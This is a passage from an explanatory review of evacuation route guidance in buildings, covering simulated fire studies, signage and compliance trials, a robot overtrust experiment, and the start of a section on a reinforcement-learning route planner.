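Without guidance, the simulated crowd underused the highest-capacity exit. In one run where that exit was blocked and more people came down from the upper floors, another exit jammed almost completely. With the wristbands, the crowd spread much more evenly over the remaining exits.

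These benefits depend on the wristbands showing the right colour. Each wristband uses the zone with the strongest radio signal, but people and walls make signal strength vary, so a wristband can pick up the wrong zone and change colour even though the controller's advice has not changed. Lopez-Carmona and Paricio-Garcia found that when everyone started on the ground floor, the system was clearly better than no guidance only if this random variation stayed below 5 decibels. With extra people from upstairs, the limit was 10 decibels. In one run at 20 decibels, wristbands changed colour so often that the evacuation took 13 minutes. Tuning the controller for the expected error improved the results.

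If the controller fails, the wristbands receive no new advice. The failure of one zone's transmitter should do less harm, because wristbands there would pick up a neighbouring zone's signal, and that zone's exit will often be a reasonable choice for the wearers too.

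## In simulated fires, who survives with guidance and who without it?

Some studies that count survivors in simulated fires compare guided people with people who find their own way, which can show whether a guidance system makes a building safer. Many others compare only shortest-path guidance with congestion-aware guidance, which can show which system is better but not whether either is better than no guidance. All the results in this section come from computer simulations published between 2013 and 2026, except for one small trial with volunteers.

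### Guided people and people with only a map

Bi's 2013 simulations of the Imperial College building include an unguided group, the people who had only a map. The guided groups followed decision nodes that used either Dijkstra's algorithm or the scout messages of the Cognitive Packet Network, and neither method took queues into account. Bi ran each case ten times with random starting positions and counted how often people ran into congestion:

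| People in the building | Map only | Scouts | Dijkstra's algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 90 | 105 | 105 |
| 60 | 308 | 373 | 389 |
| 90 | 557 | 633 | 671 |
| 120 | 834 | 905 | 952 |

With few people in the building, the group following scouts and the group guided by Dijkstra's algorithm did about equally well, while roughly 10% of the people with only a map died. People with only a map didn't know where the fire was until they reached it, and it could block their other routes while they turned back. With 90 people, the group following scouts had the most survivors, and the group guided by Dijkstra's algorithm did about as well as the group with only a map. With 120, people with only a map survived more often than either guided group.

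Bi attributes this mainly to congestion, but the congestion counts only partly support that explanation. Compared with the map alone, Dijkstra's algorithm raised the number of encounters with congestion by 17% with 30 people, 26% with 60, 20% with 90 and 14% with 120. The increase was smallest with 120 people, where guidance did the most harm. Extra queues may matter more when people are already short of time, but the counts don't measure how long anyone waited. The counts may also make congestion look less severe in a group where many people die early, because those people can't encounter any more of it.

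Constantly changing advice could be another cause. The guided people in these runs apparently accepted new advice at every place they reached. In a separate test by Bi, nobody died when people had to pass three places before changing route. The same rule might have made guidance helpful here, even in the crowded building, but Bi did not compare that version with the map-only group.

Bi's unguided group also differed from people in a real building because they knew every corridor and both exits. At The Station nightclub, most people headed for the door they had come in by. Visitors without a map would probably do worse than Bi's simulated people, so guidance could help them more. But unlike real people, the simulated people ignored queues in plain view.

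In Yen and Lin's simulated mall fires, crowding made guidance more valuable, which seems to contradict Bi's result. The fixed signs there sent people to the nearest exit, while the controller spread them out. In Bi's simulations, guidance drew people together. Whether crowding makes guidance more or less valuable depends on whether guided or unguided evacuees end up in the longer queue.

### Phones in place of signs

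There is little evidence on how phone guidance compares with no guidance. Bi and Gelenbe's survey describes a system in which phones exchanged messages and guided their owners when the building's fixed computers failed. In simulation, this backup considerably reduced the number of fatal injuries. This is close to a comparison between guidance and no guidance, but the survey gives no figures and does not explain how people without the backup chose their routes.

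Kuo, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Using Smartphones for Indoor Fire Evacuation*, tested voice guidance with 26 volunteers in a staged fire. All of them chose the safest route and got out. *Assistive Mobile Application for Fire Emergency Evacuation of Visually Impaired People* (2026) adds that the trial took place in a university basement and only 58% succeeded without the app. The difference is large, but it applies to people finding their way when they can't see the signs. The trial was also too small to show what happens when a phone system sends hundreds of people to the same stair.

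### An underground complex with several changes at once

*Study on emergency evacuation in underground urban complexes* (Wei, Deng and Zhang, 2022) simulated 15,000 people leaving a subway station and the adjoining shopping centre in Wuhan, China. The simulation had no fire, so it measured how long people took to get out, not whether they survived. Without guidance, the last person left after 1,153 seconds.

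In a second version, Wei and colleagues assigned some people to the little-used exit C and sent others out through the shopping centre. They also opened extra passages beside the ticket gates and placed walls near the two busiest exits to make people queue. The complex emptied in 917 seconds, about 20% sooner. (The paper gives the saving as 254 seconds, but the two times differ by 236.) Because they made all these changes together, we can't tell from the result how much time the guidance saved by itself.

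The flow through exit C suggests that guidance contributed. In the unguided version, nobody used this exit between 242 and 593 seconds, while crowds blocked exits B and E. With guidance, two to three people a second used it between 350 and 800 seconds. Over the whole evacuation, the average flow out of the complex rose from 13 to about 16 people a second, so exit C could account for much of the increase. But the new passages may have helped people reach exit C, and the walls may have improved the flow elsewhere.

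Wei and colleagues attribute the idle exit to people following one another, but they describe no rule that makes simulated people do this. The software's method of choosing exits seems a likelier cause. If that method leaves an exit empty for six minutes beside a crowd, guidance can easily improve on the unguided result.

### Does counting queues save more people than the shortest path?

Studies that compare the two kinds of guidance agree more closely. In Bi and Gelenbe's 2013 comparison of Dijkstra's algorithm with two kinds of scout, all three methods saved about the same number of people with 30 in the building. With more people, the scouts that counted queues saved the most. The study aimed to route people with different needs, but everyone in its simulations had the same speed and initial health.

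Survival and speed did not improve together. With 30 and 60 people, both kinds of scout got people out faster than Dijkstra's algorithm did, but about the same number survived. With 90 and 120, counting queues saved lives but hardly shortened the average evacuation time. Besides the new queues near the exits, one possible reason is that the average leaves out people who die. If a better method saves some of the slowest people, their times raise the average and can hide the benefit.

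Gelenbe and Bi (2014), in *Emergency Navigation without an Infrastructure*, found a similar pattern in a three-storey model of a shopping centre at Canary Wharf in London. They ran each case five times. With 30 people, everybody survived because the paths were wide and the building was nearly empty. With 60 or more, guidance that accounted for queues saved more people than shortest-path guidance. A version that also kept people in loose groups did slightly better with 90 and 120 people.

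Phone batteries partly explain the grouping result. People in this simulation found their position by uploading photographs, and when a phone died, its owner wandered or followed others in sight. Groups helped because members could relay data through whichever phone had more power left, and anyone whose phone had died could follow the rest. When every phone used the mobile network directly, congestion-aware routes drained more phones than shortest paths did because they passed more landmarks. Gelenbe and Bi's results therefore depend partly on the phone system, and they might differ in a building that uses signs.

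Desmet and Gelenbe's reserved routes cleared the Imperial College building roughly 30% sooner than shortest paths. This result also supports counting people when choosing routes, but the tests had no fire, so they didn't measure deaths.

### Rehearsing the evacuation on a computer

A fast computer can simulate the whole evacuation before it sends anyone a route. Bi and Gelenbe (2014), in *Cloud Enabled Emergency Navigation Using Faster-than-real-time Simulation*, proposed a system that uses such a rehearsal to find out who is likely to die:

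1. When the alarm sounds, people photograph their surroundings. A remote server matches the pictures with stored landmarks to work out where everyone is.
2. The server simulates the evacuation, using scouts that count queues. For every second, it records the queue and the strength of the fire at each place.
3. It lists the people who died in the simulation, beginning with those who started nearest to an exit, and finds each of them a new route with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm.
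4. It sends everyone a complete route, which they follow to the end.

For the new routes, the server estimates the time for each link as:

time = effective length / walking speed + people queuing on arrival / people leaving per second

A link's effective length is its real length, or much more if fire affects it. For a clear 24-metre corridor, a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second and a queue of 15 people leaving at one per second, the estimate is 20 + 15 = 35 seconds. This formula avoids the error in the scouts' estimate when queues are growing, but the rehearsal in step 2 still relies on the scouts.

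Bi and Gelenbe tested the system on a model of the Canary Wharf centre with 243 places and two ground-floor exits. They put 30, 60, 90 or 120 people in random positions and ran each case five times. They compared Dijkstra's algorithm, scouts that counted queues, and the same scouts with new routes for people who died in the rehearsal. Scouts saved more people than Dijkstra's algorithm, and adding the rehearsal gave the best result at all four occupancies. They plot the survival percentages but discuss only how the methods ranked, not how the gap between them changed with occupancy.

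They give two reasons for the advantage. On the third floor, several routes could look equally good at first, so people who relied on live advice sometimes kept changing direction. Scouts also led people close to the fire when that seemed quicker, and those people had to take a long detour if the fire then blocked the way. The rehearsal revealed both problems before anyone moved.

How well this would work in a real fire depends on the forecast. In Bi and Gelenbe's model, fire spreads at random in each run, but the server chooses new routes as if the fire's strength at every place and every second were known in advance. Bi and Gelenbe do not describe a test in which the actual fire differs from the one used to plan the routes. If the two were the same, the method had a perfect forecast, and its advantage would shrink with an ordinary one. People also receive their route only once, so the system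 as tested would not correct a mistake later.

New routes can also create new queues. The server takes the queue lengths from the rehearsal, in which the people it is now redirecting took other routes. If it sends twenty of them down the same quiet corridor, it will underestimate the queue there. Bi and Gelenbe suggest repeating the process while there is still time to correct the routes, which could catch some of these cases.

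Rehearsing the evacuation in simulation is fast only with plenty of computing power. For an evacuation lasting 136 seconds, Bi and Gelenbe estimated from the number of processor instructions that 243 linked servers would take 2.63 seconds to run the simulation and 0.39 seconds to compute the new routes. By the same calculation, one of those processors would take more than nine minutes for the simulation alone, and the evacuation would be over by then.

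The study supports rehearsing routes over following live advice in this model. Because it has no unguided group, it can't show whether people would do better with the system than without it.

### The fastest route or the safest?

Guidance that accounts for queues can also lead people closer to the fire. *Routing Diverse Crowds in Emergency with Dynamic Grouping* (Akinwande and Bi, 2014) compared routes that minimise total time, including time spent in queues, with routes that keep people ahead of the fire. In its model of the Imperial College building, everyone starts with a health level of 100, which falls with fatigue and exposure to the hazard. Below 50, people walk at half speed. Children and older people move more slowly and lose health faster than other adults.

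With 30 and 60 people, the most people survived on the safest routes and the fewest on the fastest routes. There were few queues to avoid, so people on the fastest routes took risks for little gain, and those who were hurt became too slow to escape. With 90 people, the order changed because sending everybody along the safest routes caused queues. Injured people also held up those behind them, which reduced the benefit of the fastest routes in a crowded building.

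Akinwande and Bi's method gave most adults the fastest routes and gave children and older people the safest. Adults switched to the safest routes if their health fell below 50, and anyone who reached a queue of at least four was offered a less crowded route. With 30 and 60 people, this method did as well as sending everyone along the safest routes. It was the best method with 90 people, but only slightly better than the others with 120. In the crowded cases, more people survived when they could switch than when the groups were fixed. Each case had five runs, and no case included shortest-path guidance or an unguided group.

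Kokuti and Gelenbe improved survival without counting people at all. In their phone-to-phone system, a device can choose an exit by its direction from the fire as well as its distance. The cost of an exit is:

cost = (1 − cos φ) × D² / (2 × distance to the nearest exit)

D is the distance to an exit, and φ is the angle between the direction of that exit and the direction straight away from the fire. Suppose the nearest exit is 40 metres away at an angle of 120 degrees, which means going partly towards the fire. The formula gives it a value of 30. Another exit, 60 metres away at 60 degrees, has a lower value, 22.5, so the device chooses it. If that exit were 80 metres away, its value would be 40 and the device would choose the nearer one. Oddly, an exit directly away from the fire always has a value of zero, however far away it is.

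Kokuti and Gelenbe simulated between 400 and 1,000 people in a single-storey shopping centre with eight exits, running each case 20 times. When the fire started near three of the exits, 95% to 96% of people got out using shortest paths. Another 3% to 4% got out when the routing also took direction into account, which is 30 to 40 people in a building of 1,000. When the fire started in the middle of a long hallway, the gain was about 2%. Position errors of up to 10 metres made almost no difference.

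In Kokuti and Gelenbe's simulations, people did better in a fuller building, unlike in the Imperial College simulations. There was no central alarm, so people learned of the fire by seeing it or by receiving a message from another device, and messages spread faster when more people carried devices. A larger crowd would not have this advantage in a building with a working alarm. Kokuti and Gelenbe did not simulate people without devices, so their results do not measure how many lives the messages saved.

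### How far can the numbers be trusted?

Five runs can suggest which method is better, but they give only a rough idea of how much better. If the three methods in the rehearsal study were equally good, the one that Bi and Gelenbe proposed would have only about a 1 in 81 chance of doing best at all four occupancies, so its advantage is probably real within the model. But with 30 people, one extra death in each run changes the survival rate by more than three percentage points. The charts in these studies mostly show the best and worst runs, which are a poor guide to how far off the average might be.

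Runs differ partly because the fire spreads randomly. In Kokuti and Gelenbe's model, the fire has a certain probability of moving along each link at each step. If that probability were 10%, the fire would take ten steps on average to cross a link, but about one time in eight it would take more than 20. A staircase could therefore stay open twice as long in one run as in another, regardless of the guidance.

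The Imperial College models also leave out much of what makes real fires dangerous. They spread fire along the links between rooms, but at Düsseldorf Airport, smoke entered the lounge through the air conditioning, which would not appear on a map of walking routes. The models also give each place a single hazard level instead of calculating heat, visibility and toxic gases separately.

In *Simulation research on evacuation of public buildings based on BIM technology*, Zhang and Liu (2026) used NIST's fire simulator to model a fire in a shopping mall of 87,000 square metres in southwest China. They studied how health, panic and training affect walking speed, not how route advice affects survival. The last person left after 315.5 seconds, and visibility fell to their limit of 10 metres after 418 seconds, which gives a safety margin of about 100 seconds. That margin looks fragile. Flow through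 the busiest door peaked after only 22 seconds, so people must have set off almost immediately, and a two-minute delay in setting off would use up the margin.

How the Imperial College group models queues matters even more for judging when guidance becomes harmful. In the rehearsal study, people take one second to choose a direction at each place and leave it one at a time. That rate is about right for the 1.2-metre-wide office stair described earlier, which passes 0.91 people a second. But a corridor with three metres of usable width can pass nearly four people a second, so the rule creates queues in wide spaces where people could walk side by side. In Desmet's model of the Imperial College building, staircases pass only about one person every 18 seconds. Because these assumptions about capacity differ so much, the 120 people at which guidance did harm in Bi's simulation can't serve as a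 threshold for real buildings.

Shared advice has its greatest effect when simulated evacuees always obey it, because everyone given the same route takes it. In the 2013 comparison of scouts and Dijkstra's algorithm, the simulated people also left as soon as they heard the alarm. Real people set off at different times, which shortens some queues but leaves those who start late more exposed to the fire.

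The agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bi, Gelenbe, Akinwande and Kokuti all worked in the same group at Imperial College London and used the same program, the Distributed Building Evacuation Simulator. If the program models fire or queues incorrectly, the error could affect all their results in the same way. Yen and Lin's mall simulation offers some independent support for guidance that avoids fire and spreads people out, but it also assumes that crowded passages slow people drastically.

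### Nobody dies in a crush

None of these studies describes a model of crush injuries. Bi writes that Dijkstra's algorithm causes "stampedes" by sending everyone along one route, but his results count encounters with congestion, not crush injuries. Akinwande and Bi describe health losses only from fatigue and the hazard. Kokuti and Gelenbe treat a place as overcrowded when it holds more than ten people but describe no injuries from pressure. Wei and colleagues' software makes simulated people avoid collisions, and they report only movement and clearance times.

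People in these simulations can therefore die because a queue keeps them in the building until the fire reaches them, but not because the crowd crushes them. The claim that shared advice causes crushes is an inference from the crowding that the advice creates. Bi and Gelenbe's survey discusses clogging, pushing and trampling under a different family of models, which researchers mainly use to improve building design. One of these, by Helbing and colleagues, calculates the forces between people. To test the claim, researchers would have to combine such a model with a spreading fire and a route guidance system.

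The inference is weak for the small crowds in the Imperial College simulations. The longest queue in Bi and Gelenbe's 2013 study was 25 people, who would fit in a small office at two per square metre. The inference is more plausible in a building with thousands of people. In Wei and colleagues' unguided evacuation, most people near exit B moved at less than 0.12 metres per second or stood still for several minutes. Under CFPA Europe's speed rule, such slow movement implies at least 3.4 people per square metre, about half the density at which Fruin says a crowd begins to behave like a fluid. If guidance sent more people to such an exit, a simulation that doesn't model crush injuries would show only a delay.

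## Do people follow route guidance, and what happens when only some do?

Nearly all the simulated evacuees described so far went wherever the guidance sent them. Real people may miss a sign, misread it or decide that they know better. The compliance rate is the share of people who follow the guidance. Most of the evidence on it comes from staged evacuations between 1991 and 2016, in which nobody was in danger. To study how partial compliance affects queues, researchers have used computer simulations, including a 2022 model of a metro station and a 2026 model of a road network, neither of which includes a building fire.

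### Noticing the sign

In *Experimental and Survey Studies on the Effectiveness of Dynamic Signage Systems*, Galea, Xie and Lawrence (2014) sent volunteers one at a time through an unfamiliar University of Greenwich building. When the alarm sounded, each volunteer had to get out quickly without running, and nobody mentioned signs. They first came to a T-junction where the left and right corridors were similar in length and appearance, and an exit sign straight ahead pointed left.

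In an earlier round, only 38% of volunteers noticed an ordinary sign, but everyone who noticed it followed it. The researchers then tested a sign of the same size with a lit arrow that flashed in sequence. This time 41 of 53 volunteers (77%) noticed the sign, and all 41 followed it by turning left. The 12 who missed it split evenly between the corridors. Volunteers who saw the flashing sign took an average of 1.8 seconds to choose a direction, compared with 5.7 seconds for those who did not.

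The flashing arrow changed fewer routes than these percentages suggest, because half of those who missed it still turned left, which was the correct way. Overall, 89% of people went the correct way with the flashing sign. If those who missed the ordinary sign had also split evenly, about 69% would have gone the correct way with it. On that assumption, the flashing sign corrected the route of roughly one person in five.

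Its advantage was smaller at the end of the corridor, where the correct exit was a side door. The flashing sign above that door was noticed by 51% of people and the ordinary one had been noticed by 39%, but the difference could be due to chance. Three of the 24 people who saw the flashing sign went through the door straight ahead instead, as did 18 of the 23 who missed it. In the earlier round, light had come through a glass pane in the side door, and most people who missed the sign had chosen that door. The researchers covered the pane for the new round, which seems to have made the door much less attractive.

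The researchers judged whether people had noticed a sign mainly from what they said afterwards, and checked this against video from head-mounted cameras where they could. People who happened to turn left may have been more likely to remember a sign that pointed left. The volunteers walked alone, in good light and without smoke, so the trials show how well signs work in nearly ideal conditions.

### Sending a whole platform to one exit

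The same research group then tested flashing signs on a crowd at Sant Cugat station in Barcelona. *An International Survey and Full-Scale Evacuation Trial*, by Galea, Xie and colleagues, reports the two trials from 2013, and Galea and colleagues report three more from 2014. The platform is 38 metres long and has four exits, which the researchers called A to D from one end to the other. Exit B is a lift, which nobody used in any of the trials.

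In an online survey, the researchers showed 613 people four designs for a sign marking an exit as closed, to find one that people would understand without an explanation. A large red cross over the whole exit sign was clear to 92%, while a cross over only the running figure was clear to 58%. Some people thought the cross over the figure meant that they shouldn't run.

The volunteers stood along the platform as if waiting for a train until a voice alarm told them to leave. No staff helped them. In the first trial, ordinary signs pointed to the nearest exit. In the others, the signs directed everyone to exit D at one end of the platform:

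| Trial | People | Signs | Voice message | Used exit D | Used exit D although another was nearer | Last person out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May 2013 | 139 | Ordinary | Leave by your nearest exit | 43% | 2% | 45 seconds |
| 2 June 2013 | 152 | Red crosses at A, B and C, green arrow at D | Leave by your nearest exit | 63% | 43% | 83 seconds |
| 31 May 2014 | 171 | Crosses and an arrow towards D on the same sign | Leave by your nearest exit | 67% | 49% | Not given |
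| 1 June 2014 | 139 | As on 31 May | Leave immediately | 67% | 58% | Not given |
| 1 June 2014, everyone starting beside A | 64 | As on 31 May | Leave immediately | 66% | 66% | Not given |

In the first trial, with ordinary signs, 99% of people left by their nearest exit. A week later, 63% used exit D, but 52 of them were closest to it anyway. Of the 100 people who were closer to another exit, 43 did not leave by their nearest one, compared with 2 of 81 in the first trial. This is a large effect for signs alone, especially since the loudspeaker instructions contradicted them.

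People didn't always follow the signs they noticed. In the second trial, 76% of those who left through a crossed-out exit said afterwards that they had noticed an exit sign. The cross meant they shouldn't use the door in front of them, but the only green arrow was at the far end of the platform. Of the people near exit C, who could see that arrow more easily, 71% went to exit D. For 2014, the researchers therefore put the cross and the arrow on the same sign, which helped most people but confused about a fifth. After the first 2014 trial, they also removed "by your nearest exit" from the message.

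It is unclear how much each change helped. Even if everyone had decided independently, the rises from 43% to 49% and from 49% to 58% could each have been chance, and people probably did not decide independently. On 1 June 2014, after the message changed, the share going to D rose from 22% to 68% in one group standing near exit A, and from 58% to 90% in the group next to it. Among those standing by exit C, it fell from 48% to 31%. A clearer message shouldn't make anyone less likely to obey, so people may have been copying their neighbours. In the 2013 trial, one volunteer persuaded several others to walk the length of the platform to D.

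The highest figure, 66%, comes from the trial in which everyone started at the wrong end. Twenty-two people left through exit A, and the other 42 walked past the remaining exits to D. Galea and colleagues suggest that people in this trial had more time to see the signs because they approached from a distance instead of starting right underneath them. But a few confident people could also have led the rest. About half of the volunteers had never used the station, and most of the others rarely did, so commuters with a favourite exit might behave differently.

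These trials test whether people obey signs, not whether signs can spread a crowd across exits. A computer can rank evacuation plans and choose the signs to match, but the plan here was to send everyone to exit D. In 2013, this nearly doubled the clearance time, from 45 to 83 seconds. The second crowd was only 9% larger, but 95 people used exit D instead of 60, and some of them walked the whole platform to get there.

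The evacuation would have taken even longer if everyone had followed the signs. Between 1.1 and 1.3 people a second left through Exit D on average in the two trials, so all 152 people would have needed roughly two minutes to leave that way. The extra 38 seconds would have been worthwhile if there had been a fire behind the other exits, but if those exits had only been crowded, the signs would have made the evacuation worse.

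### What the loudspeaker says

Announcements can also affect how soon people leave. *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency* (Proulx and Sime, 1991) compared five evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle, England, using different combinations of an alarm bell, staff and announcements. With only the bell, people hardly reacted at first, and the exercise lasted almost 15 minutes. When announcements told passengers what was happening and where to go, the station was empty in less than six minutes.

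Most of this difference came from people setting off earlier, not from better routes. Nine minutes is far more than the 85 seconds that the best split saves in the earlier two-stair example, so a planner may gain more from a clear announcement than from a clever choice of routes. But each method was tried only once, with different passengers each time. The order of the methods probably has little effect on so large a gap, but smaller differences between them could be due to chance.

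The study's title includes the question "Why Not Tell People The Truth?", which is aimed at managers who withhold information because they expect panic. Specific information also gives people a reason to obey. The message at Sant Cugat did not mention the signs or explain why three exits were closed. Galea and colleagues think telling people to follow the signs might raise compliance further, but they did not test this.

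### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

People can also trust guidance too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each volunteer in an ordinary task, and did so badly for half of them. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot showed the way out. All 26 volunteers followed it, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

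If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot that has already made mistakes, the true share of people who would follow it could still be as low as about 80%, because the sample is so small. But the result suggests that one bad experience may not be enough to make people cautious.

The researchers recruited 42 people in all and used the others to test different kinds of failure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they found they could stop people following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

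The volunteers may have realised that they were in no real danger. They may also have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought the experiment required it. Many were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. These explanations would make the result less relevant to real fires. However, Computerworld's *people trusted robot an emergency even when it led them astray* (2016) reports that volunteers did not trust a robot that had made mistakes when there was no simulated emergency. Politeness alone can't easily explain that difference. People may be more willing under pressure to follow any guide that seems to know the way.

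Later studies in the same line of research built on this experiment. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, filmed 14 people during robot-guided evacuations to predict how evacuees move. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) restates the finding about overtrust but adds that many factors remain unexplored. It proposes testing them in virtual reality because realistic emergencies are hard to stage.

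One of those factors is the presence of other people. Each volunteer in the 2016 experiment was alone with the robot. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people in emergencies tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in the group's earlier simulation experiments, people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. A robot may therefore have much less influence when a crowd is going the other way, even if everyone obeys it in an empty corridor.

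### How many people have to change route?

*Guiding crowds when facing limited compliance* (Mayr and Köster, 2022) simulates a crowd in which only some people follow route advice. Mayr and Köster based their model on Münchner Freiheit, a metro station in Munich where football fans crowd the shortest of three routes to the trains. The simulation has no fire, and people keep arriving throughout. They replaced the real routes with three straight corridors of different lengths, each 2.5 metres wide. Without guidance, everyone takes the shortest corridor, which is about 50 metres long.

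Four people arrive every second, or 1.60 per metre of corridor width. By Mayr and Köster's estimate, the corridor can pass 1.30 per metre, which is 3.25 people a second. The queue therefore grows by three people every four seconds. To stop it growing, a planner has to send away at least this share of the arrivals:

(arrivals − capacity) / arrivals = (1.60 − 1.30) / 1.60 = 0.19

The other 81% can stay on the shortest route because the corridor has room for them. The jam ends when the surplus evacuees take another route, and there are few of them here because arrivals only slightly exceed the corridor's capacity.

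However, 19% is the share who must change route, not necessarily the compliance rate. Some of the advice may tell people to take the short corridor, and following it doesn't relieve the queue. If a share q of the advice points to the other corridors and a share c of people comply, the condition is:

c × q ≥ 0.19

Mayr and Köster compared two simple ways of giving advice. The first recommends the short, medium and long corridors in turn for ten seconds each, so it directs people away from the short corridor two thirds of the time (q = 2/3). The second checks the density in each corridor every ten seconds and recommends the emptiest. When fewer than 60% of people comply, those who ignore the advice keep the short corridor so full that the system never recommends it (q = 1).

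| | Corridors in turn | Emptiest corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance needed, by calculation | 28% | 19% |
| Compliance at which the jam ends in the simulation | 25–30% | about 20% |
| Compliance with a median travel time of about 60 seconds | 30–75% | 20–60% |

Recommending the emptiest corridor makes better use of the people willing to comply than recommending each corridor in turn. It also treats them better, since they walk farther but have more space. When the system recommends each corridor in turn, a third of its advice sends people into the corridor everyone else is using, and the people who followed that advice may ignore the system next time.

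Sending everyone to the emptiest route can cause oscillation, as it did between the two exits described earlier. The model avoids this because people keep arriving, they respond only to the first advice they receive and so never turn back, and those who ignore the advice do not switch with the others. Desmet deliberately achieved a similar effect by giving new routes to only a few people at a time.

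The 19% figure is not a suitable target for other buildings. Mayr and Köster put the capacity of the short corridor at between 1.30 and 1.54 people per second per metre. With the higher value, diverting 4% of people would be enough. If twice as many people arrived, 59% would have to change route. Mayr and Köster also simulate 240 arrivals a minute, although they mention up to 100 fans a minute at the station that inspired the model. A straight corridor 2.5 metres wide could easily pass 100 people a minute, so any jam at the real station probably depends on its stairs and corners, which the model leaves out.

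### Why full compliance was slower for most people

The median travel time was 178 seconds without guidance, about 60 seconds when only some people followed it, and about 100 seconds when everyone did.

Without guidance, the typical person spent most of the time queuing, since walking the short corridor freely would take only about 37 seconds. Once about a fifth of people left that corridor, the queue disappeared. With 30% compliance, at least 70% of people still took the short route and got through quickly. With full compliance, people spread evenly over the three corridors, so about two thirds had a longer walk even though the short corridor still had room.

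Part of the increase comes from using the median. While more than half of the people use the short corridor, the person in the middle is usually one of them. When the system recommends the corridors in turn, the share using the short one is 1 − ⅔c, where c is the compliance rate. That share falls to half at 75% compliance, which is also where the median starts to rise. When the system recommends the emptiest corridor, the share falls to half at 50% compliance, close to the 60% in the simulation. The median then changes because the middle person is in a different corridor, even if nobody's journey has become much longer.

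In a fire, the time the last person gets out usually matters more than the median. The station model can't provide a clearance time because new people keep arriving. The result still shows that planners should not balance density for its own sake, because once the queue has gone, moving more people to a longer route only makes them walk farther.

The model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to comply and decides at once. At Sant Cugat, compliance varied greatly along the platform. Mayr and Köster report that adding small groups who stay together made little difference in several trial runs. They consider 20% compliance realistic, well below the 43% to 66% at Sant Cugat. But the signs there marked exits as closed, and people might be less willing to take a longer route just to shorten a queue for others.

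### When the planner misjudges compliance

The earlier example with two stairs shows why a planner needs some idea of how many people will obey. Suppose all 200 people will take the nearer stair, A, unless they follow advice to take B. The planner can send a message to the 85 people who should ideally take B, perhaps by phone, or tell everyone to take it:

| Compliance rate | Last person out if 85 people hear "take B" (seconds) | Last person out if everyone hears "take B" (seconds) |
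| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 229 | 229 |
| 43% | 192 | 145 |
| 66% | 173 | 191 |
| 100% | 144 | 259 |

Telling everyone to take the distant stair produces almost the perfect split if 43% comply, as in the second trial at Sant Cugat, but it is worse than no guidance if everybody complies. The targeted message never makes things worse, but it loses more than half its benefit at 43% compliance. A planner who knew the compliance rate could correct for this by sending the message to more people. At 66% compliance, about 129 people would have to receive it for 85 to take the distant stair.

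Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, try to learn the compliance rate during the evacuation. Their study concerns people driving out of a threatened region over several hours, not people leaving a building. In each period, the planner does the following:

1. It decides what share of each group to send along each route.
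2. People either follow the advice or take their usual route to the same destination.
3. The planner sees which routes they took and updates its estimate of how people respond. It also updates its estimate of road conditions from traffic reports.
4. It uses both estimates to choose the next advice.

When the planner recommends the route people would have taken anyway, their choice doesn't show whether they followed the guidance. The 63% figure from Sant Cugat has the same problem, because it counts people who were already closest to exit D.

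Compliance in this model isn't a fixed percentage. The probability that someone follows the advice is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where

x = −0.2 − 2.0 × (extra time / 15 minutes) + 1.1 × familiarity + 1.0 × past performance − 0.7 × congestion

Familiarity and past performance range from 0 to 1. Past performance measures how often recent advice was about as fast as the usual route or faster. Suppose the recommended route is clear and no slower than the usual one, familiarity is 0.5 and past performance is 0.6. The formula then gives a compliance rate of 72%. If the route takes 15 minutes longer, the rate drops to 26%. If the route is no slower but recent advice has been consistently bad, the rate is 59%. A poor recommendation can therefore make people who leave later less likely to follow the planner's advice.

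Guo and colleagues chose these weights for the simulation and did not measure them in an evacuation. The robot experiment gives some reason to doubt that people in an emergency lose trust in a guide after a few mistakes.

They tested the planner on part of the highway network of eastern Massachusetts, with four groups of 1,053 people waiting at the start and more joining them over three hours. All the usual routes shared one road, where an incident could cut capacity by 80%. The planner had learned how to choose routes through trial and error in earlier simulations. Guo and colleagues measured the result in hours of travel, adding 20 hours for each person still waiting at the end and 5 for each person still on the road:

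| Advice | Average total (hours) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27,020 |
| Equal numbers on each route | 7,981 |
| Best routes for current departures, with learning | 3,529 |
| Best routes for current departures, with the true compliance weights known | 3,505 |
| Routes planned over the whole three hours, with learning | 3,318 |

Dividing people equally, with no learning, achieved 80% of the best planner's improvement over no guidance. For a planner that considered only current departures, knowing the true compliance weights saved less than 1% more than learning them. Planning ahead helped more, because early departures could otherwise fill roads that later ones needed. In a separate comparison, updating the estimates during the evacuation saved about 3% compared with leaving them unchanged.

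The network favoured guidance because each group had an alternative that took only about half a percent longer than its usual route on clear roads. Asking people to walk past a free exit to reach another demands more of them. The planner also had twelve 15-minute periods to observe people and adjust its guidance, whereas most people in a building choose their way out within a few minutes and rarely change it. A building planner could perhaps learn fast enough if floors left one after another. If cameras showed that half of the first floor to leave had ignored the signs to the second stair, the planner could direct more people from the next floor to it.

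## What can today's guidance systems do, and what must they prove?

The most advanced route planners of 2026 learn from simulated emergencies and so far exist only as research software. Systems in real buildings are mostly simpler, with signs that change once when the alarm sounds or when staff switch them. The evidence on learned planners comes from simulations published in 2025 and 2026, while most accounts of installed systems come from companies that design or make them.

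### Safe Step

NIST calls its fire-forecasting planner Safe Step. Fang and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation, receives a score for each and gradually learns which actions lead to high scores. Safe Step's score is based on FED.

The planner uses a Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the total score a person can still expect after each possible move. During training, a network of this kind adjusts its estimate for a move towards a target:

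target = score for the move + γ × (best estimate at the next place)

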